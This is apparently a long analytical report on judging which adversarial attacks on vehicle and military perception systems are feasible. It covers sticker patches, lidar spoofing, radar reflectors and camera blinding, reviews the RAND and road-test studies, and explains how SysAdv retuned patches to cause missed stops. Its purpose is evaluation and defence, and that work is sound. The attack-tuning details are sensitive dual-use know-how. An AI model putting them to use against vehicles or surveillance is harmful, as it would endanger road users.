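Audio attacks show how quickly a judgement about which attacks are feasible can become outdated. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military systems from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested a well-known attack that adds faint static to a recording so that speech-to-text software transcribes a phrase of the attacker's choosing. The software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The attack required full knowledge of the model, and it stopped working when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. While the study was still under way, other researchers published FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that requires only queries to the model and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. An evaluator who relied only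 on the first result might have wrongly ruled out audio attacks outside a computer, although over-the-air tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

Another result from the same study is more likely to last. When Zhang and colleagues sent altered and unaltered clips over a radio link, both arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe. A better radio would change this, but a new attack algorithm wouldn't, because the problem is the radio link.

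### What a derivation can miss

One good objection to relying on basic properties is that the evaluator may not know them. A manufacturer may not publish its camera's focal length, how much the software shrinks each image, or whether a map can override the sign reader. The evaluator then has to measure these things, ask for them, or try a range of plausible values. Another objection is that basic properties change too, though more slowly than algorithms. If a new camera has twice the resolution, it will record twice as much detail across a sticker. But the evaluator can redo the calculation for the new camera, which isn't possible when a scenario is justified only by precedent.

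Evaluators can also fail to imagine an attack. Someone who thinks of a camera as a device for reading painted surfaces will list stickers and false signs. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, also describes bursts of light that keep a camera's automatic exposure from settling. The camera typically needs between one and six seconds to adjust, and the vehicle can't detect objects in the meantime. This attack is easier to think of if evaluators ask how the sensor works, not just what it looks at. They may still miss others, so they should describe a derived set of scenarios as covering only the routes they identified.

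The most awkward objection is that an attacker may get round what looked like a physical limit. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, provides a good example. It times how long each pulse takes to return and calculates

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

Suppose an attacker stands 20 metres from a lidar with a device that detects its pulse and sends a false one back. The false pulse can't arrive sooner than a real echo from 20 metres, about 133 nanoseconds after the lidar's pulse left. If the lidar takes it for an echo of that pulse, the false object appears no nearer than the attacker. One attack in the survey by Modas and colleagues had roughly this limitation, but another added a delay and produced false points nearer than the attacker. This presumably works because a sufficiently late reply arrives just after the lidar has sent its next pulse, and looks like a quick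 echo of that one.

The attacker still couldn't answer a pulse before it arrived. The inference that false objects must be farther away was wrong because it also assumed that the lidar would match every reply to the right pulse. Evaluators should write down such assumptions next to each limit, because a new attack is much more likely to break an assumption than a law of physics.

### Five questions

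An evaluator can derive most of a scenario by asking what the sensor measures, what an outsider can alter, who controls the distance and angle, how long the target stays in view, and what the attacker can learn. The answers define the attacker's action space, the attacker's knowledge and the conditions of use. The attacker's goal has to be derived separately, by asking who would gain from a failure.

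The table gives answers to the first two questions for common vehicle sensors, with some of the limits that Modas and colleagues report.

| Sensor | What it measures | What an outsider can alter | Limits in the reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | Echoes of sound pulses | Drown out echoes or imitate them | Worked only on slow vehicles; up to 10 metres when reversing |
| Radar | Echoes of radio waves | Drown out echoes or imitate them | Worked only on slow vehicles; attacker had to find the sensor's frequency |
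| Satellite positioning | Signals from satellites | Send stronger counterfeit signals | Receiver first had to lose its lock on the real satellites |
| Lidar | Echoes of laser pulses | Send false pulses, blind the sensor, or place a specially shaped object | Attacker needed technical details of the sensor |
| Camera | Visible light | Put up stickers or false signs, or shine a light into the lens | Blinding in one set of tests worked only from 0.5 to 2 metres |

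The last column is less reliable than the two before it. A camera will always measure light, but the two-metre range is specific to particular light sources and a particular camera, and a stronger light might work from farther away.

None of these attacks changes the data after the sensor has captured it. Modas and colleagues exclude such changes as a matter of computer security, because the attacker would already need complete access to the system. This exclusion is sensible for a test of roadside attacks, but it would be a bad one for a photo-sharing site, where anyone can upload an altered file.

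How much an attacker controls distance and angle depends on the attack. Someone unlocking a stolen phone with a false face can hold it wherever it works best. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't steer the cars, but can predict their approach quite well because they follow the lane. Someone hiding a vehicle from the air has the least control, because the enemy decides where to fly and how far to zoom. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), a comparison of attacks on aerial detectors, lists viewing distance, object size and lighting among the conditions that the attacker can't control.

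How long a sign stays in view depends on speed and distance. In the road test by Wang and colleagues, the approach from about 50 metres at 5 mph took around 22 seconds, or about 670 frames at 30 frames per second. At 50 km/h, it would take 3.6 seconds, or 108 frames. The slower approach is harder for an attacker who wants to hide the sign, because the pattern must work for longer, but easier for one who needs the car to misread the sign only briefly. An evaluator who tests at one speed should therefore say which kind of attacker that speed favours.

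What an attacker can learn depends on the product. An attacker can buy a car and watch its dashboard but usually can't inspect the model, and an enemy in a war may not even be able to submit a test image. Secrecy may offer little protection, though. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, attackers who had to guess the model's design and training data still did most of the damage that attackers with full knowledge did.

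### How much of a patch the camera can see

For a camera, distance and size together determine how much of a pattern reaches the model. Light from the two edges of a sign crosses at the lens and continues to the image sensor. This makes two triangles of the same shape, one in front of the lens and one behind it, so the image is to the focal length as the sign is to its distance:

pixels across = focal length in pixels × width ÷ distance

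The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel. A 6 mm lens on a sensor with pixels 0.006 mm wide has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. With that camera, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide and a patch 0.2 metres wide have the following widths in the image.

| Distance | Sign | Patch | Width of the sign covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 15 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 cm |
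| 30 m | 25 pixels | 7 pixels | 3 cm |
| 15 m | 50 pixels | 13 pixels | 1.5 cm |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 20 pixels | 1 cm |

At 30 metres, each pixel averages the light from a 3 cm square. If the patch is a mosaic of 1 cm squares, the camera blends nine of them into one colour. No algorithm can avoid this by choosing better colours for the small squares, because only the averages reach the model. An attack that depends on detail finer than about 3 cm therefore cannot work at that distance with that camera.

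The calculation rules out fewer attacks than one might expect. A patch seven pixels across still gives the attacker about 49 pixels to choose, and a coarse pattern designed for that size might be enough. The patch also covers the same 7% of the sign's bounding box at any distance, so the sign loses detail along with the patch. The calculation also gives no reason to rule out a larger patch, a false sign or a bright light.

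These pixel counts also depend on the lens, the software and the viewing angle. Doubling the focal length doubles the number of pixels across the sign. But many detectors shrink the image before processing it. If the image is reduced to a third of its width, the sign at 30 metres falls from 25 pixels to about 8, and the patch to about 2. Viewing the sign from an angle narrows it further, in proportion to the cosine of the angle, so at 60 degrees from head-on it looks half as wide.

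Whether this matters depends on when the car has to act. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3.5 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop. To prevent that stop, a patch has to hide the sign while the patch is only about seven pixels across. If its pattern becomes visible only at 10 metres, the car should already be braking, which makes the scenario doubtful. A false speed limit can be a reasonable scenario for the same camera and patch, because some cars display a new limit only as they pass the sign, so an attack that works only at close range could still succeed.

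### A Jeep filmed from the air

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from the American military's AI systems. In their near-future scenario, software searches for the object in aerial images, radar images and intercepted communications, and people review what the software finds. The researchers left out decoys, which create false detections, because time and resources were limited and their sponsor preferred to exclude them.

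They also left out digital delivery, in which the attacker alters the data on its way to the model. To do that, an enemy would first have to break into the military's network, and could then launch more destructive attacks. The enemy in their scenario can therefore only use physical means, such as paint, stickers, reflective surfaces and altered radio transmissions.

This derives the scenario from the attacker's access, and it works well for an intruder in a hurry but less well for a patient one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone inside the network could subtly manipulate data while keeping their access, whereas a destructive attack would probably reveal their presence. They also call digital attacks a large attack surface. Leaving them out was a decision about the study's scope, not evidence that such attacks don't matter.

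For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran three detectors on the video. One was trained on satellite images from the xView dataset, one on overhead pictures of cars in towns, and one on drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. The attacker had complete knowledge of all three detectors. The researchers designed one patch to withstand changes in size.

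In the first test, which was digital, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models. The conditions strongly favored the attacker, because the patches were added to images from the datasets on which the models had been trained, and printing and weather could not degrade them.

The drone footage gave very different results. Without patches, all three models located the Jeep in most frames, though none had a category for Jeeps and the xView model often labelled it a building. With patches, the models had trouble locating the Jeep correctly, but only when the drone was fairly close. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the patches stopped working.

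Even the successful attacks had modest effects. In the example frames from 100 feet, the patches made the models detect the Jeep as two objects instead of one. This is a detection error, but it would do little to help an enemy hide, because a person reviewing the detections would still look in the right place.

The digital and physical tests also differ in too many ways to show how much each change contributed. The physical tests used new pictures, different terrain and another type of vehicle, and the patches had been printed and filmed. Comparing the low and high flights is more informative because the Jeep, patches and models stayed the same, and it supports the explanation that the patches became too small to see. But this evidence comes from one vehicle and one filming campaign, and the researchers illustrated it with sample frames without reporting a success rate.

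Zhang and colleagues then extrapolate to a full-scale scenario in which the aircraft watches from 250 km. They suggest that an enemy would plausibly need patches at least as large as football fields, but they didn't build or film one. The camera formula shows that this estimate depends heavily on the lens. If a 1-metre patch stopped working beyond 30 metres, it would have to be about 8 km wide to fill the same number of pixels at 250 km through the drone's lens. But a surveillance camera made for that distance would have a much longer lens. If it showed the Jeep as large as the drone did from 30 metres, it would show the original patch just as clearly, leaving aside haze.

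So the 100-foot limit reflects the Jeep's size in pixels. These patches failed when the Jeep was small in the picture, whatever the distance. This makes one of the study's recommendations look sensible, because if a detector can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, the enemy needs a patch far too large for the vehicle to carry.

### Later tests from the air

Physical tests from the air were still rare in 2021, when *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* pointed out that two earlier studies of aerial patches had tested them only digitally. The paper assumes an attacker who wants to hide cars in one chosen place and has access to the detector, perhaps because it is open-source. This attacker can prepare for a particular car park, which is a narrower task than hiding a vehicle that drives through desert and woodland.

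Researchers have since designed patches to handle changes in size. *CBA* (2023), a paper on attacks that use the area around a target, describes an earlier method for adapting patches to varying scales. If such methods work well, the 100-foot figure depends partly on the patches and not only on the cameras. These methods can't restore detail that the camera has averaged away, but they can make better use of the coarse detail that remains.

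*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tests printed patches from greater heights than the one at which the Jeep's patches failed. Its cameras look down from about 40 metres (130 feet) in a side street and about 60 metres (200 feet) over a car park. The patches lie on or around the vehicle's roof, in sun and shade, while the vehicle is parked and while it is moving. Height alone doesn't show whether these results contradict or confirm the earlier one, because with the same lens, a patch twice as wide spans as many pixels at 200 feet as the original did at 100. A fair comparison would require the number of pixels across each patch and the smallest vehicle that each detector can recognise.

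### Reflectors in a radar image

A printed patch doesn't work against radar because radar doesn't detect ink. Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from many positions into one detailed image. Surfaces that reflect the pulses straight back look bright. To change the image, an attacker has to add to the energy the radar receives, either by reflecting its pulses or by transmitting false ones.

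Zhang and colleagues studied corner reflectors, cheap three-sided metal objects that send radar pulses back towards their source. A reflector only a foot wide can appear on radar as an object with an area of 500 square metres. The limit on patches doesn't apply here, because the radar only has to receive a strong echo, not resolve a pattern.

The test was a simulation. The researchers trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar images made by pasting pictures of vehicles onto larger backgrounds. They then calculated the echo of a reflector and added it to the images.

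| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Mean average precision is the average precision score used in Armory's tests, averaged over vehicle types. The fall to 32% could come from missed vehicles, badly placed boxes or wrong labels, so it doesn't show how many vehicles the reflectors hid.

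The recovery to 56% is encouraging for the defender, but it applies only to a reflector in the position the model was trained on. An enemy might respond with several reflectors or larger ones. Zhang and colleagues expected that a large enough reflector could obscure a whole scene, but they didn't test this or put a physical reflector in a field. They would have preferred to generate complete new radar images to show how the reflector's echo combined with its surroundings, but their computers weren't powerful enough. The published attacks on models trained with the same vehicle images had all been digital too, so they had no physical result to compare with.

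The researchers gave another reason why reflectors are a poor way to hide, one that doesn't depend on retraining. Bright spots in radar images are usually man-made, and simple software can find them without AI. An enemy who puts a reflector on a vehicle may fool the detector but still prompt someone to send a camera to look. This reason rests on how radar works and how analysts use its images, so it should still hold when the model changes.

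They conclude overall that AI doesn't appear to add vulnerabilities to radar that an enemy would exploit in the field, but this evidence can't support so broad a conclusion. They didn't test transmitters, which they thought could fool people and AI alike. They argued that an enemy with such a transmitter would have no reason to target only the AI. This is plausible, but it's an argument about what the enemy would prefer, not a measurement.

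### Scenarios from physics in driving safety

Engineers who test automated cars for ordinary accidents also have to justify the conditions they choose, because they can't test every road in every kind of weather. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sets out the Physical Principle Approach Process, part of a method the association first published in 2020.

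The association explains why it rejects two simpler approaches. One is to drive until the statistics are convincing, but this could take about 11 billion miles, and the manufacturer would have to start again after changing the system. The other is to build scenarios from recorded traffic and accidents, but these include only what people have recorded, and public driving data, mostly images and vehicle paths, often don't show why a sensor failed.

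The Japanese method starts instead from the parts of the driving task: perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do, and controlling the car. For each part, engineers list what can go wrong. Because "rain" is too vague for this purpose, they ask what the water does, such as weakening a sensor's signal or reducing the tyres' grip.

For perception, they make a large grid for each type of sensor. The rows list possible causes of failure, such as a badly mounted sensor, snow on its cover or a reflective barrier. The columns list ways the sensor can fail, such as a weak signal from the target or a strong one from something else. Manhole covers and metal road joints, for example, are both small spots that reflect radar differently from the surrounding road, and the association rates the effect of each as large. Causes in the same column work through the same mechanism, so engineers can test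 one of them, provided it is severe enough to represent the conditions in which the car is meant to operate.

They then set the range of severity from legal limits or environmental records. If the authorities close a road when visibility drops below 50 metres, the car needn't cope with thicker fog there. Rainfall records and the height of the sun provide other ranges. The car passes if its whole system, with all sensors working together, avoids collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

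Engineers still use recorded traffic to look for significant omissions in the theoretical list and to estimate how often each condition occurs. The association compared its traffic scenarios with accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan. Checking a list derived from principles against events that its writers didn't choose partly answers the objection about unknown properties.

ISO 34502, an international standard for automated driving on motorways and similar roads, takes the same approach. It recommends looking for risks in the driving environment while considering only the system's general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and not the limits of a particular machine-learning model (ISO, 2022). Evaluators can then reuse the analysis for another car driving in the same conditions, although the exact worst case still depends on details such as where the sensors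 are.

This is very close to the argument from basic properties, and it shows the argument's main weakness for adversarial testing. An adversarial patch exploits what a particular model has learned. A physical calculation can show that 49 pixels of the patch will reach the model, but not how the model will respond to them. ISO leaves such questions to a separate analysis that starts from the system, and an adversarial evaluation needs both the physical analysis and the system analysis.

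### When the disturbance is deliberate

ISO 34502 excludes misuse and cybersecurity, yet ISO uses stickers on traffic signs as an example of a problem that falls between two standards. Security specialists identify the attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, and the safety evaluation then checks whether the car is robust enough against them. This division makes sense because several steps of the physics-based method stop working when someone causes the disturbance on purpose.

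The most obvious problem is setting the ranges. Rainfall records are a good guide to how hard it will rain, but no similar record exists for how large a sticker an attacker will use. Legal limits don't help either, since the attacker is probably already breaking the law. The range has to come from what the attacker can reach, carry, pay for and leave in place without someone removing it.

If mud and snow block the same part of a sign, an engineer may reasonably test only one of them. A computed patch covering the same area may also push the model towards a particular wrong answer, so passing the mud test isn't good evidence that the system would pass a patch test. Failing the mud test is more informative, because an attacker can use mud too.

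An attacker can also combine conditions that would rarely coincide by chance. Suppose that low sun dazzles a camera at a junction for 1% of the hours in a year, and that a tree branch hides the sign there for another 1%. If the two are independent, they coincide for about one hour in 10,000. But an attacker can look up when the sun will be in the right position and hold a branch in front of the sign at that time. An engineer can often justify leaving out such a rare combination when the disturbances are natural, but if they could be deliberate, the evaluator has to ask how difficult the combination would be to arrange.

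Finally, an attacker can adapt when engineers improve a system, whereas making a lidar better at seeing through rain doesn't change the rain. If engineers retrain a radar detector to recognise a vehicle with a reflector at its centre, the attacker can move the reflector. The evaluator should then keep the facts about the sensor and the scene, and repeat the search for an attack against the improved system.

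## Success against a model and success against a system

Engineers can make a car harder to attack without changing the neural network that recognizes road signs. Suppose they program the car to remember each sign it detects until it has driven past. Stickers still fool the network as often as before, but one correct reading during the approach is now enough to display the sign on the dashboard. Testing the car may therefore show a large improvement that testing only the network would miss.

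Model-level success means that an attack makes one model give a wrong output, and researchers usually count it frame by frame. System-level success means that the attack changes what the whole system does, for example by keeping a stop sign off the dashboard. A scenario must name the one it measures, because neither guarantees the other. (For the same reason, a knocked-over stop sign always defeats the camera but may not defeat the car.)

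Researchers also have to specify in the scenario where the system ends. In their road test of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues judged success by the dashboard display, although a driver who looks up will still see the sign. Others judge it by whether a simulated car crosses the stop line or hits something.

### Four cars on a roof

The road test is good evidence of how much the two kinds of success can differ. Wang and colleagues took three published methods of hiding signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They used two surrogate models to make patterns with each method. Of the four cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. They tested each of the 30 combinations of method, surrogate and pair three times.

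Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. But the other two worked on every approach. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that could read both types.

The published rates also did not predict which attack would work. One of the successful patterns came from RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and the FTE paper had reported success against an unidentified commercial car, but the attack failed against all four cars here. An evaluator who tested only the attack with the best published record would have concluded that every car was safe.

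The attacks probably didn't fail because they were poorly reproduced. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because none was open-source, but the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models they were designed for. The cars also couldn't have gotten the signs' locations from a map, because the researchers had only just put the signs on the roof.

Three tries are too few to establish the success rate of any one combination. An attack that works on half of all approaches has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. But the 28 ineffective combinations failed in all 84 tries, so most of them must have had low success rates under those conditions. Wang and colleagues say that 30 tries per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

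The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Spatial memorization

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the sign's former position. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The stop sign stayed on the dashboard until the car had passed the spot, and a new speed limit appeared when the car reached it. The researchers call this spatial memorization. The car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes, whereas an ordinary tracker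 drops a lost object within about three seconds.

A car with this kind of memory gives a hiding attack many chances to fail. Let *d* be the distance at which the car can first detect the unaltered sign, *v* its speed, and *t* the shortest time for which it must see the sign to store it. The car travels *vt* metres in that time, so the approach contains

*m* = *d* ÷ (*vt*)

detection moments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. If *h*₁ to *h*ₘ are the chances that the attack hides the sign at each moment, and the moments are independent, then

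chance of hiding the sign from the system = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₘ

Someone who wants the car to display a false sign has the opposite advantage, because the car only has to store it once. If *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the chances that the false sign registers at each moment, the chance that it never registers is the product of the chances of failure, so

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₘ)

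In practice, researchers measure success in a few distance bands rather than at each detection moment. If *m* moments are divided equally among *n* bands, each band contains *m*/*n* moments. Wang and colleagues therefore raise each band's success rate (or, for a false sign, its failure rate) to the power *m*/*n* before multiplying the results. They call the resulting measures SysHA, for hiding attacks, and SysAA, for appearing attacks.

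An average over frames can't replace these calculations. Suppose an attack fails in every frame on the far half of the approach and succeeds in every frame on the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, whether the goal is to hide a sign or to make one appear. But if the car stores the signs it detects, the hiding attack always fails, because the car has already stored the sign on the far half. The appearing attack always succeeds, because the car detects and stores the fake sign on the near half.

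### Ten detection moments

An attack that succeeds more often at a single moment can succeed less often against the whole system. Suppose a vehicle has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A patch with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time hides it throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign with only a 10% chance of being detected each time is detected at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

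The moments on a real approach are unlikely to be independent, because they share the same light, print and dirt on the lens. In the table, the averages stay at 90% and 10%, but the relationship between the moments changes.

| Relation between the ten moments | Hiding attack succeeds | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| Weather matters: hiding works 100% of the time at each moment on cloudy days and 80% on sunny ones; a false sign registers 0% and 20% of the time | 55% | 45% |
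| All ten moments go the same way | 90% | 10% |
| Exactly one moment in ten differs from the rest on every approach | 0% | 100% |

(The second row assumes equal numbers of cloudy and sunny days, with independent moments within each day.)

The average success rate at a single moment is therefore compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 0% to 90% for hiding, and from 10% to 100% for a false sign. When shared conditions make the moments succeed or fail together, the true overall rate moves away from the one calculated by assuming independence and towards the single-moment rate. Multiplying the rates then makes hiding attacks look too weak and false signs look too strong. There is a hint of this in the road test, where every combination either worked on all three approaches or failed on all three, as one would expect if the outcome depended mostly on conditions that stayed the same that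 afternoon.

SysHA also depends on how long the car takes to store a sign, which outsiders don't know. Wang and colleagues found only that one second was enough for the cars that remembered signs. In a separate test against a detector whose workings the attacker knew, RP2 succeeded in an average of 56.8% of frames between 0 and 30 metres. At 35 mph, its SysHA would be about 20% if storage takes a full second, 4% if it takes half a second, and practically zero if it takes a twentieth. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range of storage times and three speeds to get a SysHA of 6.6%. By the same method, SIB's success rate fell from 87.1% of frames to a SysHA of 45.1%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

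For attacks transferred to six other public models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. This is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars, and Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the cars' resistance. The results for individual cars don't support this very well. One car did not retain the stop sign in any memory test, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car that any attack fooled does have memory. Memory may well have stopped some of the attacks, but something else must have protected the car that didn't retain the sign, perhaps a detector that differed from the surrogates.

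The calculation is more convincing as evidence that model-level success rates can mislead when comparing attacks. SIB includes one method for hiding signs and another for making them appear. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding method fooled it in about three times as many frames as the appearing method. After accounting for the system's memory, the hiding method's system-level score was 45.1% and the appearing method's was 87.6%. A later refinement to appearing attacks raised the average share of frames fooled by more than a fifth, but raised the system-level score only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler attack already succeeded almost every time.

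An attack that turns one speed limit into another needs a different rule for success. The attacker has to fool the car while it is still far from the sign if the car keeps its first reading, or when it is close if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test which of these the cars do.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues, who tried to hide a Jeep from a drone, made a similar calculation. They estimated that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the detector would still correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they judged to be enough for a clever algorithm to track it accurately. The figure matches video at 30 frames a second, at which 100 frames last 3.3 seconds.

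This average doesn't require the frames to be independent, but a steady supply of detections does. If they were independent, the vehicle would have only about a 5% chance of going undetected for ten seconds. But if the patch fails only when the aircraft banks and its camera films the vehicle from the side, the detections could be clustered. In ten minutes of video, the 1% of frames in which the detector finds the vehicle could all fall in one six-second turn, leaving it hidden for the other nine minutes and 54 seconds. The Jeep test gives some reason to expect such clusters, because the patches stopped working when the drone climbed above about 100 feet. A higher flight would have produced a long run of detections, and a lower one might have produced few.

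How the system uses a single detection matters just as much. With the settings that Jia and colleagues describe for cars, a tracker starts to follow an object only after six frames of steady detection. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of a detection, six detections in a row would take about a thousand years on average, so the same patch would defeat this tracker almost completely.

A surveillance system could instead send every detection to an analyst, including the false ones. At 30 frames a second, a detector that raises a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 does so about eleven times an hour. Joining up isolated detections can also be hard. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the algorithm would have to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. This would be easy with one Jeep in an empty desert but difficult in traffic.

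The 3.3-second estimate is a good reason to doubt that a patch effective in 99% of frames hides a vehicle. But it doesn't show that the system would find the vehicle, because that depends on when the patch fails and how many detections the system needs.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Ningfei Wang, who also led the road test, had earlier worked with several of the same co-authors on *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which followed attacks through to the car's movement. They filmed printed stop signs from a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, divided this range into nine bands, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and controls. As the car approached a stop sign, the software randomly deleted detections to match the rate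 measured for that distance. They counted a violation if the car passed the stop line.

The researchers tested five pairings of an attack with a detector, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None of the attacks caused a violation at any speed where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. Yet the highest success rate against the detector alone was 71.2%, for RP2 against YOLO v2, an older detector.

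The measurements behind that figure show why it was so misleading.

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average share of frames in which the detector missed the altered sign, weighting the nine distance bands equally. In five of those bands, the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Most of the attack's apparent success was therefore due to the detector's short range. Counting only signs that the detector could find without the attack would have shown this before any vehicle simulation.

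The other attacks failed mostly because they worked at the wrong distances. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the YOLO v3 detector still found the sign altered with SIB in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already following it when the car had to brake.

### Designing the attack for the system

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with a method they call SysAdv, which takes the car into account in two ways. One is to weight each sign size by how long the sign appears at that size as the car approaches. Earlier attacks were optimised with equal weight on all sizes, but a sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. Its width in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the time it spends near a given size is proportional to 1/*s*². A sign therefore stays near 15 pixels wide 25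 times as long as it stays near 75 pixels.

It also limits the attack to the distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign and the last point at which the car can still brake in time. Hiding the sign after that doesn't help the attacker, because the car is already stopping or can no longer stop before the line.

The table shows the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line, for the speeds at which it always stopped at an unaltered sign.

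| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, while success against the detectors alone, over all distances, rose by only 17 to 21 points. For RP2, success against the detector rose from 71.2% to 87.8% over all distances, but from 33.1% to 84.6% within the distances that matter. Someone who read only the overall rates would see a moderate improvement to an attack that already seemed strong, and miss that it went from causing no violations to causing one in every run.

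The zeros in the table depend on the tracker and the brakes. When the researchers repeated the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with other settings, the original version caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another, both with gentle braking. With hard braking, it caused none. The study therefore shows that the older attacks were harmless to most of the simulated cars tested, not that they are harmless to automated cars in general.

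The simulation also deleted each detection independently, which probably makes the car look more robust than it is. One of the trackers drops an object only after 40 consecutive frames without a detection. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently, the chance that it hides the sign throughout any particular run of 40 frames is about 1.5%. A real camera that loses the sign in low sun might lose it for all 40.

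Results for stop signs don't necessarily apply to other objects. The researchers also tested a patterned T-shirt designed in earlier work to hide its wearer from a detector. In the simulation, the car hit the wearer in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. The comparison doesn't show how often the car would have hit a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. All of these attacks used full knowledge of the detector, and none was tested on a real car driving itself past a sign.

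### AdROD's choice of attack

By 2026, researchers were using SysAdv to test defences. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that repeatedly generates new, slightly different detectors, so that an attacker can't prepare a patch for the exact ones in use. One version runs ten of them on every frame. A lighter version switches them on when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

For their outdoor test, Wu and colleagues chose a SysAdv patch because of "its strong digital-to-physical transferability and system-level effectiveness". This is a much better reason than precedent, because those properties matter if the patch is to threaten a car. But SysAdv had demonstrated them with particular detectors and a particular camera, and the outdoor results show that it may not have them with others.

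Against the undefended detector, the patch was ineffective from 20 to 12 metres because the camera couldn't capture enough of the pattern. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all of them between 8 and 4. A car travelling at 20 km/h and braking gently needs about 4.4 metres to stop. It would have a clear view of the sign for the first 8 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, and then lose it. A car whose tracker retains the sign would probably stop, while one whose tracker soon drops it might not, even though the patch's success rate against the detector is the same for both.

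With the defence running, the average success rate fell to 2.5% for the full version and 5.8% for the lighter one. The rates were higher in a test with a third party's vehicle and a wider-angle camera, where one SysAdv patch fooled the two versions of the defence in 31.0% and 34.5% of frames, compared with 75.9% for the undefended detector. Whether the defended system is safe at those rates depends on which frames the patch fools.

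Wu and colleagues cite the 2023 study on this point and test the complete loop from camera to brakes in a simulator. Their simulated car begins to stop once it detects the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended car missed more stops as it went faster, presumably because it had fewer frames in which to detect the sign three times. With the full defence, the car missed no stops at any speed. With the lighter defence, it missed stops only at 40 km/h, and rarely.

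This is good evidence that the defence helps with the driving task its designers built it for. It covers one kind of junction and one stopping rule, though. The three-frame rule makes it difficult to hide a sign but could make it easier to plant a false one, and AdROD doesn't address false signs.

### When good perception scores hide bad driving

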